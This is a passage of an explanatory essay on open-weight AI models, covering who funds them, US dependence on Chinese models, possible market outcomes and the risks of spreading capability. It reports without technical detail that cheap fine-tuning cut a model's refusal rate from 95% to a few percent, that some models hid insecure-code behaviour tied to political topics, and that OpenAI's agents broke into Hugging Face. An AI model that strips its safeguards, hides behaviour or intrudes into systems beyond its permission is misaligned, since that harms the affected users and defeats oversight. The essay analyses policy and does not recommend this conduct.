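Many companies publish open models mainly to get noticed, because one good model can win users without a sales team. Some then sell services built around their models. Moonshot and Z.ai (the Chinese company behind the GLM models) sell coding subscriptions that are in heavy demand, even though anyone can download their models' weights.

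Lambert expects these reasons to support fewer developers over time. Closed companies will consolidate as training gets more expensive, and open ones will probably do so sooner because they have less revenue. The survivors could make the small, specialised models that Lambert recommends, which cost much less. But those models would still need a good base model, and the best small base models often come from companies that can also afford to make large ones.

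States and public bodies could pay instead. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The American institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models, which had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. The Swiss and Olmo models are much more open than Qwen but have a far smaller reach.

### Reliance on Chinese models

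Many of the open models that Americans use come from China, and some American politicians see this as a danger. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs say models are even harder to remove, because people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

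The investigation contains evidence against the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. DoorDash had no contract with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them, and neither those developers nor the Chinese government can switch off a model that DoorDash has already downloaded.

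China's influence would come more from its future models than from those it has already released. The House report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It also says that Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they cover with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If that support ended or came with conditions, users could keep their old models but might have to find another supplier of new ones. Artzi also thinks China's industrial policy explains much of the rise of its open models, but warns that outsiders can't know how independent the companies are.

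Keeping one's own copy of a model doesn't remove hidden behaviour. The House report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Chinese models can carry ideology and security flaws into foreign systems even if nobody in Beijing acts. Owners can test for such behaviour, but ordinary tests may miss it.

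American closed models also carry a risk for foreign users, who can lose access to them. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected all users because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company in Brazil running Qwen on its own servers would not have been affected.

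The committee chairs want an American alternative to Chinese models, and their twelve recommendations include a national initiative for open models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models in September, according to The Star (2026), *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*.

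There is some evidence that users would adopt a good American model. OpenAI published two open models in 2025, and by May 2026 the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, was the most downloaded model in its size class. It had 68 million downloads, nearly twice as many as its closest competitor, a Qwen model. The ban would protect public agencies but also take cheap models away from their contractors, so it would work best if a good American alternative were available first.

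### Three possible outcomes

These layers could develop in three broad directions. A few companies could provide almost everybody with general models. Small models could take over cheap, private and offline work while the general providers kept the rest. Or capability could spread so widely that most organisations ran models about as good as the best. The result depends on several conditions:

| Condition | A few general providers | A mixed system | Wide diffusion |
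|---|---|---|---|
| What users value most | Longer projects and beating rivals | Different things in different jobs | Jobs with a ceiling on quality |
| How far open models trail | Further each year | By a steady number of months | By less each year |
| Who pays for open models | Almost nobody | A few large companies or states | Many companies, states and public bodies |
| How hard models are to run | Hard enough that most people rent | Easy for narrow jobs | Easy for almost any job |
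| Law | Limits on publishing strong models | Limits only for sensitive uses | Free publication |

The late-2026 figures fit the mixed system best. Open models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, while companies with closed models probably collect most of the money. The Toulouse model predicts this kind of split, with high-value customers staying on premium models. Fogelson and colleagues also expect concentration in some areas and diffusion in others, depending on whether the relevant ability has a ceiling.

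The mixed system is most vulnerable on funding. Alibaba could decide by itself to stop publishing small models, and the ones already on people's computers would keep working but gradually become outdated. Developers switched from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen in about two years. If Lambert is right about consolidation, their next switch might be to a closed model.

For capable models to spread widely, open models would have to catch up, somebody would have to keep paying for them, and ordinary organisations would have to learn to run them. If even one of these conditions failed, for example because governments banned the publication of strong models, there could be only a few providers.

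### The danger of spreading capability

Some abilities are dangerous even in models far behind the frontier. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous to the hospital when a better model exists. CNAS therefore judges Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. On this view, a steady lag of a few months only delays the danger, because everyone eventually gets an ability that laboratories had thought too dangerous to release.

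Computer security is the clearest example. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to an early version of Mythos because of its skill at attacking software. The House report says that by September an American laboratory had found that the latest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Epoch AI then ran a realistic test of whether GLM-5.3, an open model from the same company, could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from its security fixes, whose code the developers publish before users receive the update. The model succeeded against six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

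A hosted service can notice harmful requests and close the account, but someone with their own copy of an open model can remove its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's model on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

GLM-5.3 is probably far too large for a home computer, since its predecessor GLM-5 has more than 250 billion parameters. But models that run on a single graphics card tend to gain the abilities of larger models later. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this takes less than a year.

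The number of people with access matters as well as what they can do. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with it. The yearly chance that at least one of N holders does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

If each holder of a model independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack, and every attack succeeds unless someone stops it, the chance of at least one successful attack is 0.1% with ten holders and 63% with 10,000. If the other holders used their own models to stop 99% of attacks, the chance with 10,000 holders would fall to about 1%, still ten times the chance with ten holders and no defence.

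The example assumes that a few large holders are no more likely to misuse a model than ordinary people, and that their misuse would do the same kind of harm. Supporters of diffusion dispute this. Korinek and Vipra warn that companies controlling AI able to do any intellectual work could gain unprecedented political as well as economic power. A company could abuse that power gradually and legally, without any single disaster. Artzi adds that a variety of models could protect against everyone adopting one way of thinking.

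Supporters of open models argue that if many people hold models independently, they can act as a check on the few companies that would otherwise control them. Researchers can examine an open model's weights for hidden behaviour, and customers can leave a provider that raises prices or changes its terms. Newspapers and courts can analyse documents without asking the company they are investigating for access to a model. Programmers can use a strong open model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

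These checks don't all need a model as good as the provider's. A small model can let a customer leave a provider or help a journalist read a leaked archive. It is much less useful against a frontier model used to break into a network or win a lawsuit, because the result depends on which side has the better model. Defence against attacks also takes time and staff. A browser company may fix a flaw in days, but a small hospital may take months to install the update.

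A few providers would be easier for regulators to supervise than many. Artzi points out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was a company to hold responsible. Fogelson and colleagues note that if capability spreads widely, governments would have to get many developers to comply, or enforce rules through the hardware itself. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

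The strongest case for restriction therefore applies only to publishing models with particular abilities. It gives no reason to hold back the model that recognises cassava diseases, or one that sorts a bank's messages. A general-purpose small model is harder to judge, because its developer has to estimate what it might be able to do after other people have removed its safeguards and trained it further.
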